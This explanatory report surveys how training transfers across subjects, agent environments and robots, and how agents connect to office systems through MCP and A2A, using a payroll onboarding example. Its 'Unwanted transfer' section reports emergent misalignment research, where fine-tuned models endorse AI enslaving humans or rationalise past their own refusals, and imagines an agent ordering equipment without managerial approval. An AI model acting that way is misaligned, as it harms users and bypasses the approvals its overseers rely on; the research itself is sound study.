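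Cheng and colleagues suggest that pre-training explains the difference. Qwen2.5's pre-training data included a great deal of mathematics, code and science, so further training in almost any subject could improve its use of that knowledge. Scores on harder tests improved less, even in mathematics and programming. Compared with training on the full range of mathematics problems, training mainly on hard ones raised the 7-billion-parameter model's score on AIME 2024 by 5.9 points but lowered its score on basic programming exercises by 9.2.

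These results aren't encouraging for Priya's employer. The right-to-work check is a small legal question, and much of payroll is reading tables. Both resemble the subjects that gained least from training on other subjects.

### From puzzles to mathematics, and from images to text

In *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary*, Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues (2026) trained OLMo3-7B-Instruct-SFT, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on four kinds of logic puzzle and no mathematics. In one kind, the model had to join islands with the right number of bridges. It first imitated another model's correct solutions and then practised by reinforcement learning. The researchers tested it on 100 very hard mathematics problems, with 32 attempts at each, and counted a problem as solved if any attempt was right, a measure called pass@32.

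The model solved 16% of the problems before the puzzle training, 23% after imitation and 29% after ordinary reinforcement learning. It reached 36% with a version of reinforcement learning that gave extra reward for unusual but correct solutions. The test had 100 problems, so each step is only six or seven more solved, which could partly be luck, but the total gain of 20 is harder to explain that way. Gains on two other mathematics tests were smaller.

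To find out what had carried over, Maniparambil and colleagues used a classifier to label each passage of the model's reasoning with a category such as calculating, checking, trying out a guess or backtracking. Before the puzzle training, the model checked its work about once in every ten attempts at a mathematics problem. After imitating puzzle solutions, it checked four times per attempt and began trying out guesses. Ordinary reinforcement learning then produced longer runs of calculating and checking, but guesses fell by 70% and backtracking by 80%. The reward for unusual solutions brought both back towards their earlier levels. This is unusually direct evidence that a way of working, rather than a set of facts, can transfer between subjects.

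Skills may also transfer between images and text. Kimi Team's *Kimi K2.5* (2026) describes a large model from the Chinese company Moonshot that went through reinforcement learning on tasks with pictures, such as counting objects and reading charts. Its scores on three tests without any pictures then rose by about two points:

| Text-only test | Before visual training | After |
|---|---|---|
| Broad knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 84.7% | 86.4% |
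| Graduate-level science (GPQA-Diamond) | 84.3% | 86.4% |
| Long documents (LongBench v2) | 56.7% | 58.9% |

Kimi Team suggests that practice at picking out structured information from images also helped with text. That is plausible, but additional reinforcement learning of any kind might have produced some of the gain. On the science test, the gain amounts to about four more correct answers out of 198. Transfer from text to images looks more important in practice. Fine-tuning on text alone was enough for the model to use tools on images, and adding visual examples at that stage gave much worse results in early trials. Kimi Team attributes this to pre-training on text and images together. If the same holds for office software, a model that has learned payroll rules from text might be able to apply them to a scanned form.

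### New skills or old knowledge

When training a model in one subject improves its results in another, the model may have transferred a new skill. Other possible explanations are that the training only brought out a skill the model had already learned in pre-training, or that the test questions were in its training data.

Cheng and colleagues review the evidence that training draws out abilities a model already has. Yue and colleagues had found that reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to solve a problem in one attempt, but that the original model catches up when both get many attempts. This suggests that the original could already find the solutions and that training only made them more likely. Other researchers improved models' mathematics by rewarding random or even wrong answers, or by training on a single example. A random reward can't teach a model mathematics, so those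 gains must have come from abilities it already had. These methods worked well on Qwen models and much less well on others.

When Cheng and colleagues repeated the test with many attempts, the results depended on the subject. On AIME 2024, the original 7-billion-parameter model caught up with the trained one at 64 attempts, but the 32-billion-parameter original never did. On zebra puzzles, where the solver works out from clues which person lives in which house, the trained models stayed ahead at both sizes. These puzzles are probably rarer in pre-training data than mathematics, which would leave the models more to learn from further training. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) argues that a training run mostly reinforces answers that were already likely at first, but can raise the probability of good answers that were initially unlikely if it continues for long enough.

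Repeated attempts can't fully settle the dispute, because a very unlikely solution is hard to distinguish from an impossible one. If a model has a 0.1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, it has about a 3% chance of solving it at least once in 32 attempts. If the chance per attempt rises to 5%, the chance over 32 attempts rises to about 81%. That would look like a new ability, although the model could in principle have found the solution before. The distinction hardly matters to an employer, who can't use a payroll agent that gets the form right only once in a thousand attempts.

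The puzzle experiment suggests that both explanations are partly right. Maniparambil and colleagues chose a model that already had mathematical knowledge, and they describe the gain as better search and checking over that knowledge. Ren and colleagues found the same combination with Countdown, a game where players combine given numbers to reach a target. Worked solutions to the game raised Qwen3-14B's score on AIME 2024 from 14.7% to 41.7% and its science score from 44.1% to 53.0%, although the game contains no science. The AIME score of InternLM2.5-20B, a larger model that started out weaker at reasoning, rose only from 1.7% to 2.3%. Habits such as checking and backtracking can transfer, but they help only if the model has relevant knowledge to apply them to.

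Memorised test questions are a more awkward problem. They would normally raise a model's scores both before and after training, which creates no false gain, but training might make the model better at retrieving memorised answers, and this would look like better reasoning. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave a Qwen2.5 mathematics model the first 60% of each question in MATH-500, a popular test. The model completed the rest of the question exactly in more than half of cases, but never did so on a newer set of questions. Gains in mathematics by Qwen2.5 models therefore deserve some suspicion, particularly gains from training with random rewards.

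Memorisation can't explain all of the transfer, though. Cheng and colleagues generated new zebra puzzles for their test, so the models could not have seen them. The puzzle experiment used a different family of models, and Ren and colleagues saw similar transfer in several families. Memorisation also wouldn't easily explain why the puzzle-trained model started checking its work.

If drawing out what a model already knows is a large part of transfer, the value of transfer to Priya's employer depends on what was in the pre-training data. That data probably covers employment law and common payroll programs but not the company's own pass system, in which case training the model on mathematics won't draw out knowledge of that system.

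### Unwanted transfer

Narrow training can also change behaviour that nobody meant to change. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that contained an undisclosed security flaw. In conversations unrelated to programming, the model then sometimes said that AI should enslave humans, or gave dangerous advice. It gave such answers about 20% of the time on a selected set of questions, whereas the original model never did. Betley and colleagues call this effect emergent misalignment.

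They also trained a model on the same flawed code but changed only the user's request, which now asked for insecure code for a computer security class. This model behaved normally in other conversations, so the code alone was not the cause. The earlier model seems to have generalised from answers that harmed a user who hadn't asked for flaws to harmful behaviour elsewhere.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI later looked for the mechanism in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They found features inside GPT-4o that correspond to morally dubious characters and become more active after such training. Strengthening the main feature produced harmful answers, and suppressing it reduced them. Fine-tuning on a few hundred harmless examples largely reversed the effect. Shared features let Claude 3.5 Haiku use the same addition in a sum and in a citation, but they can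 evidently also spread bad behaviour.

Ren and colleagues found that even harmless training data, in this case mathematics, made models more willing to answer dangerous requests. Before the training, the models often refused briefly. Afterwards, they tended to begin with a warning, rationalise answering (for instance, by calling the request educational) and then give the harmful details. Such rationalising appeared in 6.3% of responses before training and 67.3% after. When the training solutions included only the final steps, without the exploratory reasoning, the figure was 31.0%, so the mathematics itself was probably not the main cause. Ren and colleagues suggest that the models had learned to keep looking for a way past any obstacle, including their own refusals.

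The same habit could cause trouble in a workflow. If Priya's manager hasn't approved the laptop, the agent should wait. An agent that has learned to treat every obstacle as a problem to solve might look for a way to order it anyway.

### Training on several subjects at once

Because transfer is unreliable, developers usually train models on many subjects. Cheng and colleagues found that a model trained on all six of their subjects generally matched or beat models trained on one. Training on all six helped most in the subjects where transfer was weakest. Their full-scale models scored 39 and 45 out of 100 on zebra puzzles, while comparable models trained mainly on mathematics or science scored no more than 1.2.

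Developers can either mix the subjects in one training run or train a specialist in each and merge the specialists. If the specialists started from the same model, developers can merge them by combining the changes to each one's weights and adding the result to the original weights. *To Mix or To Merge* (Wang, Long and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches on Qwen3-4B in mathematics, programming, science, instruction following and tool use. Over nine tests, the mixed model averaged 61.2% and the best merged model 61.0%. Mixing needed only 63.7% as much computing time. Merging may still appeal to a company that wants separate teams to work on separate subjects.

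Wang and colleagues saw little interference between the subjects and some useful transfer. Training on mathematics raised one science score to 58.5%, while training on science raised it only to 53.8%. But tool use, the subject closest to Priya's workflow, gained almost nothing from the others, at least in a model this small. The model scored 50.1% on a test of tool calls before reinforcement learning, and between 49.6% and 50.6% after training on mathematics, programming, science or following instructions. Training on tool use raised the score to 59.1%.

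## Transfer to unfamiliar tools, software and robots

Tool use probably gains little from training on other subjects because acting takes more than knowledge and reasoning. A model can answer a science question given only the question, but an agent also has to deal with an environment, such as a website, a payroll program or a simulated kitchen.

A new environment can change what the agent sees, what it can do and what its actions lead to. Priya's employer might switch to a payroll program that shows a page full of menus instead of a short form and requires a pay group before it accepts a salary. "Save" might store a draft in the old program but send the entry for payment in the new one. Mistakes can also affect later steps, unlike in an exam where a wrong answer leaves the next question unchanged, because a wrong click changes the next screen, perhaps to one unlike any in the model's training.

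### Harder tasks and new environments

*Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (Xi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) measures how well agents cope with such changes. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train two small Qwen2.5 models, with 3 and 7 billion parameters, in five simulated environments. In WebShop, the agent looks for a product that fits a description. In SearchQA, it answers questions using a search engine. In TextCraft, it makes items from recipes, and in ALFWorld, it does household chores. BabyAI is a simple grid world.

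They first kept the environment the same and changed only the difficulty. The table gives the larger model's scores on hard tasks, out of 100.

| Environment | Before training | After training on easy tasks | After training on hard tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 17.4 | 77.5 | 81.4 |
| SearchQA | 10.4 | 21.1 | 27.0 |
| TextCraft | 16.0 | 47.4 | 57.3 |
| ALFWorld | 21.4 | 89.7 | 94.6 |
| BabyAI | 47.9 | 76.1 | 77.9 |

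Training on easy tasks raised hard-task scores by 40 points on average, nearly as much as the 45 points from training on hard tasks. The agents seem to have learned how each environment works, which helps with any task in it. They also worked more efficiently. After training on easy BabyAI tasks, the smaller model needed about 4 turns per task instead of 11.

Much less of the improvement carried over to other environments. Training improved the smaller model by 51 points on average in the environment where it trained, but by only 3.3 points in the others. For the larger model, the averages were 41 and 3.4 points. The next table shows how many points the larger model gained or lost in each environment.

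| Trained in | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | ALFWorld | BabyAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | +57.9 | +2.1 | +7.1 | −2.4 | +12.2 |
| SearchQA | +18.5 | +14.9 | +1.6 | −9.8 | +13.3 |
| TextCraft | +9.7 | +1.0 | +47.3 | +4.9 | +11.0 |
| ALFWorld | +5.7 | −1.6 | +2.5 | +65.4 | +5.9 |
| BabyAI | −18.3 | −1.8 | +5.6 | +1.6 | +21.8 |

Across both models, transfer was negative in 12 of the 40 combinations. The largest gain was from SearchQA to WebShop, and the cause is fairly clear. The untrained agent pasted the whole shopping request into the search box and then got lost in the results. After practice with a search engine, it searched for the key details and picked out the right item. Transfer to ALFWorld was harder. Xi and colleagues attribute this partly to ALFWorld's feedback, which is "Nothing happens" for every invalid command, so the agent can't tell what to fix.

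The largest loss is harder to explain. BabyAI lists the available actions at every step and WebShop doesn't, and Xi and colleagues think the agent came to depend on the list. That may explain part of the loss but can't explain all of it, because the same training, with the same list, nearly doubled the smaller model's WebShop score, from 15.3 to 28.4. The pattern reversed in ALFWorld, where the smaller model fell from 13.2 to 4.5 and the larger one improved slightly.

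Agents also fail differently in unfamiliar environments. Xi and colleagues had another model sort the failures by type. In WebShop, losing track of the situation accounted for 4.3% of failures by agents trained there and 21.9% of failures by agents trained elsewhere. One agent trained in ALFWorld, asked to answer a question in SearchQA, kept repeating nearly the same search and got the same results each time.

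The remedy is to train in the new environment too, which worked well. Xi and colleagues trained the larger model in one environment and then in a second, for all 20 ordered pairs of the five environments. After training in WebShop and then TextCraft, for example, the model scored 82.5 in TextCraft, slightly more than a model trained only there, and its WebShop score fell only from 86.5 to 86.3. This limited forgetting is expected because reinforcement learning is on-policy. Training in all five environments in sequence worked about as well as mixing them, although agents forgot more in ALFWorld and SearchQA.

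Training order mattered more for environments the agent had never seen. A model trained in BabyAI and then SearchQA beat one trained in the reverse order by 15.6 points in TextCraft and 10 in ALFWorld. Xi and colleagues suggest that BabyAI's detailed feedback makes it an easier place to start.

### Choosing where to train

Developers can't build a practice copy of every program that an agent might meet, so they want to know which environments best prepare it for the rest. In *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) looked for the properties that make an environment good preparation. They used reinforcement learning to train Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta with 8 billion parameters, in one of four environments at a time. The environments were WebShop, ALFWorld, SciWorld (a simulated laboratory) and Sokoban (a puzzle about pushing a box to a target without getting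 it stuck).

Before this, the model imitated examples from every environment except Sokoban, because it could hardly do any SciWorld tasks without help. The last column of the table is the average change in its success rate in the three environments where it did not train afterwards.

| Trained in | Characters in a typical observation | Steps per attempt | Change elsewhere (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
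| SciWorld | 2,851 | 43.5 | −2.2 |
| Sokoban | 3,114 | 44.0 | −3.7 |
| WebShop | 3,063 | 33.9 | −4.7 |
| ALFWorld | 1,572 | 42.0 | −6.7 |

All twelve scores behind the last column fell, whereas most of the scores in Xi and colleagues' experiment rose. The results differed even for the same pair of environments. Training in ALFWorld raised the larger Qwen model's WebShop score from 28.6 to 34.3 but cut the Llama model's success rate there from 38.3% to 30.5%. The models come from different families, and the Llama model had already trained on shopping tasks, so it probably had more shopping skill to lose. Neither experiment found large average gains in unfamiliar environments.

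Liu and colleagues conclude that training in an environment does less damage if the environment gives the agent a lot of information to read and requires long plans. WebShop gives the agent a lot to read but requires less planning, and ALFWorld's observations are short. Realism mattered less than one might expect. SciWorld resembles ALFWorld, except that the agent handles objects in a laboratory instead of a home. Yet the model scored 13% on SciWorld after training on the abstract box puzzle and 10% after training on ALFWorld's household chores.

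Four environments are very few for separating two properties, and Liu and colleagues call this evidence indicative rather than conclusive. Their measure of planning is also rough, because they counted every failed attempt as 50 steps. An environment therefore scores highly if the model often fails there, whatever the reason. ALFWorld scores within two steps of the two best environments.

The researchers did rule out one simple explanation, that a model loses more ability elsewhere when it learns more in its own training environment. They trained a model for longer in Sokoban, until it had gained 68 points there, more than the models trained in ALFWorld or WebShop had gained in their own environments. The Sokoban model still kept more of its ability elsewhere than the other two.

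They then tested the effect of information directly by adding irrelevant details to the observations in half of the training attempts. An agent that had to slice an apple might also read that the wall was blue. The average loss elsewhere shrank from 4.7 points to 0.3 for the model trained in WebShop, from 6.7 to 5.5 for ALFWorld and from 3.7 to 2.5 for Sokoban. This is stronger evidence than the comparison of four environments because the tasks stayed the same. But the added text was useless, so the agents may have benefited from learning to ignore distractions rather than from having more to learn about. Office programs have distractions too, such as menus, notices and fields that don't apply to the case.

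The initial imitation helped the model keep its skills in the environments it covered, but hurt its performance in one it didn't. When the model then trained in Sokoban, its success rate in WebShop fell by 11%, compared with 56% for a version that had skipped the imitation. But when the model trained in WebShop, its success rate in Sokoban, which wasn't among the examples, fell by 36%, while the version without the imitation improved by 2%. If office software behaves similarly, a developer who prepares a model on popular payroll programs could make it worse at the less popular one that Priya's employer uses.

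Liu and colleagues also found that letting the model reason step by step during training helped preserve its performance in other environments, though this did not always improve its results in the training environment.

### Controlling robots

Transfer to robots is harder because a language model learns mainly from text and images, while a robot has to produce movements. For years, researchers relied on robot data to train models. Google DeepMind's Gato (2022) was a single network that could play video games, caption images and stack blocks with a robot arm, mostly after training on examples of those tasks. In the Open X-Embodiment project (2023), many laboratories pooled recordings from 22 kinds of robot and found that data from one kind could help another.

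Many specialised robotic systems are now vision-language-action models, which take in camera images and an instruction and produce movements. More recently, *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026), a study at Anthropic, tested whether general language models from several companies could control a robot without such training. It found that the score depended as much on the robot's body and the method of control as on the model.

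Models that directed a simulated arm's movements themselves completed between 0 and 5.5% of kitchen tasks, such as putting a plate on the stove. They did far better when they supervised a vision-language-action model, which proposed the movements. The pair still did worse than the specialised model alone, except on tasks that the specialised model couldn't manage, where the strongest language models helped. Writing a program to control the robot was also useful. Several models wrote one that kept a four-legged robot balanced for almost two seconds, but none got a collapsed humanoid robot to stand up.

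The models were also too slow to keep a legged robot upright in real time. That would take about 83 decisions a second, and they made fewer than one. Berman and colleagues paused the simulation while each model decided what to do.

Berman and colleagues also invented a task, TwinFlipper, that no model could have encountered before. It is based on pinball, and the model has to keep a ball in the air for as long as possible. Small, controlled bounces work better than the more obvious approach of hitting the ball hard. On this task and on balancing a pendulum, newer models were mostly no better than older ones at the first attempt, but they improved more on later attempts, once they had feedback on what had gone wrong. The models couldn't have memorised a solution to TwinFlipper, but material about pinball and physics in their training data may still have helped.

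### What "not trained for" means

Four months later, a general model did much better with a robot. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports that the model of that name, released in November 2026, scored 64.9% on RoboDojo. Its predecessor, Fable 5.1, scored 27.6%, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 29.8%.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *RoboDojo*, designed this test to cover many kinds of handling. In its simulated part, a robot with two arms attempts 42 tasks in five groups:

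| Group | Tasks | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Generalization | 12 | Coping with new objects, backgrounds, lighting and clutter |
| Memory | 6 | Using something seen earlier, such as an object that has left on a conveyor belt |
| Long-horizon | 8 | Completing many dependent steps, such as sorting several objects |
| Precision | 8 | Making exact movements, such as inserting tubes into narrow holes |
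| Open | 8 | Following new instructions that call for familiar skills |

Chen and colleagues run each task 50 times and average the results of the five groups, so that a large group doesn't count for more. They calculate a success rate, which counts only completed tasks, and a score that gives credit for partial progress. Anthropic doesn't specify on its product page which of these the 64.9% is, and the two could differ greatly. On OSWorld 2.1, a test of using a computer, Fable 5.2 scores 89% with partial credit but 55% without it, according to the blogger thezvi in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*.

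The same post quotes Anthropic's announcement, which describes better robot control "even for robotics tasks on which it has never explicitly been trained". A video with the announcement showed the model controlling robots as they solved a puzzle cube, unscrewed a bottle cap and drew a picture. The announcement also says the model beat most systems built specifically to control robots on RoboDojo.

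If a model has never explicitly trained on a task, its developers have not given it demonstrations of that task or rewarded it for succeeding. But it may still have trained on other robot tasks, and its training almost certainly included reading text about robots, writing code for them and finding objects in images. A puzzle cube, for instance, has well-known solutions, so the model might only need to learn how to turn the faces with a gripper.

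Anthropic's statement also doesn't refer to RoboDojo specifically. Chen and colleagues published the test's usual layouts and 3,500 demonstrations. If a model was trained on web pages collected after July 2026, its training data could include descriptions of the tasks, even if nobody trained it to do them. The designers' own demonstrations leave out the eight Open tasks but include skills those tasks use, such as grasping. The overall score averages the Open tasks with the other groups, so it can't show how well a model handles the Open tasks.

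The result is still just as useful to somebody with a robot. When knowledge from reading helps with a robot arm, that is transfer, and a rather distant kind. But the result is evidence of what broad training can do, not of what a model can do in a field entirely new to it.

GPT-6 Astra had earlier led RoboDojo's public ranking for a short time. Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs* found that Astra did very well on tasks that needed general knowledge, such as arranging number tiles to make the largest possible number, but struggled with precise movements. The best specialised models had the opposite strengths. Astra led because enough of the tasks depended on general knowledge, and a couple more precision tasks might have put another model first. Its understanding of the instructions seems to have transferred better than its physical control.

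General models have also done well on another set of simulated robot tasks. An agent based on a language model leads NVIDIA's leaderboard for these tasks, succeeding in 86.0% of attempts, while the best vision-language-action model succeeds in 49.2%. Skills learned in simulation can also transfer to physical robots. The Decoder describes a small programming model whose success at stacking cubes rose from 4% to 44% after it practised writing robot code in simulation. The same model then succeeded 76% of the time with a real arm.

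Phillip Isola argues in MIT's *Robot-Use Agents* that any robot with an internet connection could become a tool for such models. He thinks models such as Fable and Astra are starting to overcome the older objections that language models are too slow and understand space and cause and effect too poorly. Priya's employer could eventually use an agent that orders the laptop and has a robot take it to her desk.

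### A payroll program the model has never seen

Suppose the agent has to add Priya to the payroll in a program that wasn't in its training. A current model is far more capable than the small ones tested by Xi and colleagues and by Liu and colleagues, so their scores can't be used to predict how often it would succeed. Their comparisons are still a guide to where it is likely to have trouble.

If the agent had already practised in this program, dealing with Priya's single name would be a harder task in a familiar environment, the kind of change that agents handled best. In a new program, the agent could have trouble even with an ordinary employee. It would probably understand what a salary, a tax code and a start date are, as Astra understood the number tiles. It would know less about how the program behaves, such as whether "Save" sends a payment or a blank field means zero, and if the program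 looked familiar, the agent might not check these things.

The employer could reduce the risk by letting the agent practise in a test copy of the program with invented employees. Newer models in the robot experiments improved most after seeing the results of their first attempts, and mistakes made in a test copy would not pay anyone the wrong amount. Error messages such as "Surname missing" would also help, because the agent could see what to fix. If a form fails to save without explanation, the agent is in the same position as the agents in ALFWorld.

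As with manuals in the context window, the agent might have to repeat this practice for the next employee. A company that makes payroll software could instead use reinforcement learning to train a model in its program, although this would be worthwhile only if the program had many users. Xi and colleagues' results suggest that the model would keep most of what it had learned in other programs.

Changing the agent's task may be easier. The robot experiments went better when a model could give a general command and leave the movements to other software. In payroll, a single function for adding an employee would similarly save the agent from navigating unfamiliar menus. The agent would still need to supply the right details, and someone would have to build the function and connect it to the model.

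## Connecting a model to many systems

A function for adding an employee to payroll helps an agent only if the agent is told that the function exists, can supply the right details and gets the result back. Priya's ten steps involve about half a dozen programs, and each program needs a connection like this. The company also has to decide what the agent may do through these connections, and what should happen when one program does its part and the next one fails.

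### One tool call from start to finish

Step 3, creating Priya's user account, might take a single tool call. The details below follow *Tools* (2026), part of the widely used Model Context Protocol standard, but other formats work similarly.

A small program called a server sits in front of the account system and gives the harness a list of its tools. Each entry has a name (such as "create_account"), a description in ordinary language, and a schema that specifies the details the tool needs and their format. The harness puts these entries in the context window with the manager's instruction. These entries are often the only information the model has about the tools. If the description of "create_account" doesn't mention that the tool also emails new employees their logins, Priya may get hers before anyone meant to send it.

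The model compares the instruction with the descriptions and picks a tool. It then writes the tool's name and the arguments, which are the details for this call: Priya's name, her start date and the HR record number from step 1. The harness sends the call to the server, which checks the arguments and runs ordinary code to create the account.

The server returns a result, and the harness adds it to the context window. If the model wrote "Monday" as the start date, the result might be an error message that a date such as 2026-12-07 is required. The specification classifies this as an error that a model can correct, so the harness should show it to the model, which can then fix the date and try again. A call to a tool that doesn't exist produces a different type of error, which models are less likely to recover from. Once the server returns Priya's new login, the model makes its next decision,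 perhaps to assign her software licences.

Later calls sometimes have to refer to something an earlier call created, such as a half-finished laptop order. The server can return an identifier for the order, called a handle, which the model copies into each later call. In its notes on the 2026 revision, the Model Context Protocol (2026) team argues that this is often better than tracking the order out of the model's view, because the model can see the handle and pass it from one tool to another. But the model can also lose or miscopy the handle during a long job, so the harness should keep its own copy.

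### What the two protocols standardise

Connecting five AI products to twenty office programs would take 100 connectors if every pair needed its own. With a shared format, each product and each program needs only one, for a total of 25. The most common format is the Model Context Protocol, or MCP, which Anthropic introduced in 2024. TechInformed's *NSA warns enterprises over security gaps in AI agent protocol* reports that Anthropic later donated it to the Agentic AI Foundation, which Anthropic had founded with OpenAI and the payments company Block. The Model Context Protocol (2026) release announcement reports nearly half a billion monthly downloads of the main software kits, and Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* reports over 950 servers in the directory for Claude alone.

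The current version dates from 28 July 2026. It standardises how a server lists its tools, how a harness calls them and how results and errors come back. It also lets a server return a question for the user in the middle of a call. For example, a tool for deleting files can return "Delete 3 files?", and the harness then repeats the original call with the user's answer attached. For slow work, an optional extension lets the server return a task handle instead of a result, and the harness checks on the task later.

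A common format makes programs easier to connect, but it doesn't make them behave alike, and a developer can still describe a tool badly. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *MCP-Universe RL*, used MCP to train a 20-billion-parameter model separately in three settings, changing only a short specification of the tasks, tools and scoring. The success rate rose from about 11% to 43% in fixing software bugs, from 22% to 52% in web research and from 48% to 55% in using everyday applications such as shops and customer records. The last setting, which is the closest to Priya's workflow, improved least. All these scores are on the training tasks, so they don't measure how well the model would do on new ones.

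The Agent2Agent protocol, or A2A, covers work that one agent hands to another, possibly at a different company. Suppose the laptop supplier has its own sales agent. Priya's employer can't see that agent's model, tools or plans, and Ghumare (2026), in *A2A v1.0*, explains that the protocol's design assumes as much. It standardises four objects:

| Object | What it holds | In the laptop order |
|---|---|---|
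| Agent card | What the agent can do, where to reach it and how to log in | "Takes business orders for laptops" |
| Task | A piece of work with an identifier, a state and a history | The order for Priya |
| Message | Text, files or data that the agents exchange | "Which keyboard layout?" |
| Artifact | What the task produced | The order confirmation |

A task's status starts as "submitted" and then changes to "working". The task can pause if the supplier's agent needs more information or authorisation, and it ends as "completed", "failed", "cancelled" or "rejected". The employer's agent can check the status periodically, keep a connection open for updates or have the supplier's agent send a notification.

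A2A reached its first stable version in March 2026 and joined MCP at the Agentic AI Foundation in August. The foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026) lists uses in finance, supply chains and Huawei's phones, and claims the backing of over 150 organisations, though the foundation hosts the protocol and so isn't a neutral source on its popularity. The stable version added signed agent cards, which let a customer check who issued a card but not how well the agent does its job.

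### Working through the screen

Many office programs have no server for an agent to call, so the agent has to use them as a person would. The harness takes a screenshot, and the model replies with an action, such as clicking at a certain point or typing "Priya". The harness performs the action and takes another screenshot. On a website, it may also give the model the page's underlying text and a list of its buttons, so that the model doesn't have to judge positions from the screenshot.

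This works with almost any program, but the model must infer things that a tool call would make explicit. For example, a greyed-out button may be the only sign that a required field is empty. The method is also slow, as the experiment with breast-scan reports showed. The screen also shows every button the login allows, including "Delete employee", whereas a server can offer only a tool for adding employees.

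### Finding the right tool among thousands

Every tool description takes up part of the context window. A few dozen fit easily, but some collections contain over ten thousand tools, far too many to show a model at once. A search program can narrow them down by comparing the request with each description. However, a search for "get Priya ready to start on Monday" might well return calendar tools and miss the payroll tools, and search scores can't show which results the job requires.

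In *Training Small Language Models for Transferable Tool Selection*, Zhou, Magesh and colleagues (2026) trained small models to direct the search for tools. The model first splits the request into substeps, such as "create a user account" and "order a laptop". For each substep, a standard search program finds up to 15 tools whose descriptions share words with the substep, giving more weight to rare words. The model then reads those descriptions and picks a tool.

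The researchers trained Qwen3 models on a collection of 1,419 tools, first by imitating examples and then by reinforcement learning. They rewarded the choice of tool only if it was exactly right. For the plan, they combined two measures:

precision = substeps that find a needed tool ÷ all substeps

recall = (1/N) × the sum of 1/rank over the needed tools found

Here N is the number of tools the request needs, and rank is a tool's place in the search results. Suppose a request needs two tools, and the model writes three substeps. The first substep finds one needed tool at rank 1, the second finds the other at rank 4, and the third finds nothing useful. Precision is 2/3 and recall is (1 + 1/4)/2 = 0.625. The reward is their harmonic mean, about 0.65. The model would get a higher reward by dropping the useless substep and wording the others so that the right tool comes first.

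On new requests for the same collection, the 8-billion-parameter model chose exactly the right set of tools 41.5% of the time. Llama-4-Maverick, a Meta model with 402 billion parameters, managed 30.6% with the best of four ways of prompting it. Zhou and colleagues then gave the small model four other collections without any further training:

| Collection | Small model before training | Small model after training | Llama-4-Maverick, best prompting |
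|---|---|---|---|
| ToolBench G2 | 11.2% | 25.8% | 20.8% |
| Gorilla | 8.0% | 29.9% | 16.0% |
| CRAFT | 53.4% | 69.0% | 47.9% |
| TaskBench | 55.3% | 72.8% | 80.6% |

Training on one collection helped with all four, which is good evidence that skill at choosing tools transfers. The evidence for planning is weaker. Requests in Gorilla and CRAFT need only one tool each, so the model did not have to split them into steps. On TaskBench, which needs several tools from unfamiliar fields, the large model won by searching as it went instead of planning first. Zhou and colleagues conclude that planning requires some knowledge of the field.

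Llama-4-Maverick dates from April 2025, so the small model hasn't beaten anything close to today's best. The method also assumes that no substep needs the result of another, which isn't true of Priya's workflow. The agent can't know whether it needs a visa-checking tool until it has read her nationality in the HR record.

### When one step succeeds and the next one fails

Suppose the agent creates Priya's account and the laptop order then fails, leaving her with a login but no laptop. Within a single database, software can group changes into a transaction, which makes either all of them or none. The agent can't do that here because the account system and the supplier's shop are separate systems with separate owners.

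If the connection drops before the supplier replies, the agent may not know whether the order went through. It may then end up with two laptops if it orders again, or none if it doesn't.

The usual solution is to make the request idempotent, meaning that sending it twice has the same effect as sending it once. Some requests already are, such as setting Priya's start date to 7 December. For an order, the harness can attach a unique key, such as "laptop-for-record-4417". The supplier's system stores the key with the order, and if the same key arrives again, it returns the original confirmation instead of creating a new order.

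*Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), security guidance from the US National Security Agency, notes that MCP doesn't enforce repeat-safe behaviour and that developers may overlook it. The number MCP gives each message can't serve as the key, because the specification requires a new number when the harness repeats a call with a user's answer. The harness, not the model, should create the key, because a model that creates a new key for the second attempt will order a second laptop.

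Retrying doesn't help if the supplier has stopped selling that laptop. For failures of this sort, the computer scientists Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed the "saga" in 1987. A saga is a sequence of steps, T₁ to Tₙ, each of which takes effect on its own. Every step that might need undoing has a compensating action, C, which reverses its effect as far as possible. The system then aims for one of two outcomes. Either all the steps take place,

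T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ

or the system stops after some step j and compensates in reverse order:

T₁, …, Tⱼ, Cⱼ, …, C₁

In Priya's case, T₁ could be the HR record, T₂ the account and T₃ the laptop. If T₃ fails, the system disables the account and then withdraws the record. That would be right if Priya had turned down the job, but not if the laptop were merely out of stock. In that case, the agent should keep the account and order a different laptop. Garcia-Molina and Salem also allowed for this, by letting a saga continue forwards from a saved point. The designer of a workflow engine decides in advance whether it goes back or forwards. An agent has the advantage of being able to look at the reason for the failure, although it can also misjudge that reason.

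Compensation rarely undoes a step completely. The company can disable an account, but it can't unsend a welcome message, and a colleague may already have shared files with the new login. So it makes sense to leave the steps that are hardest to reverse until last. Compensating actions can also fail and need to be retried, so they too should be safe to repeat.

Saving progress lets a job resume after an interruption. The harness can log each intended action and its key before making the call, then add the result afterwards. This is safer than keeping the only record in the context window, which a crash can wipe and a long job can outgrow. After a restart, the harness skips the actions that have results. An action without a result may or may not have gone through, so the harness can check the supplier's system or send the action again with the same key.

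A pause can also last so long that the agent can't resume the task. Model Context Protocol gives the example of a shopping basket that expires after 24 hours without activity. If Priya's manager takes three days to approve the laptop, the agent will find that its handle no longer works and have to start a new order.

While an agent works, other people and agents change the same records. Luo and colleagues gave every training attempt its own copy of the environment, because attempts sharing one would have overwritten each other's work and spoiled the scores. A company has only one real payroll, so people and agents have to share it. If HR moves Priya's start date while the agent is filling in the form, the agent may save the old date over the new one. The payroll program can prevent this by giving each record a version number and refusing any change based on an earlier version.

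### Whose permission the agent uses

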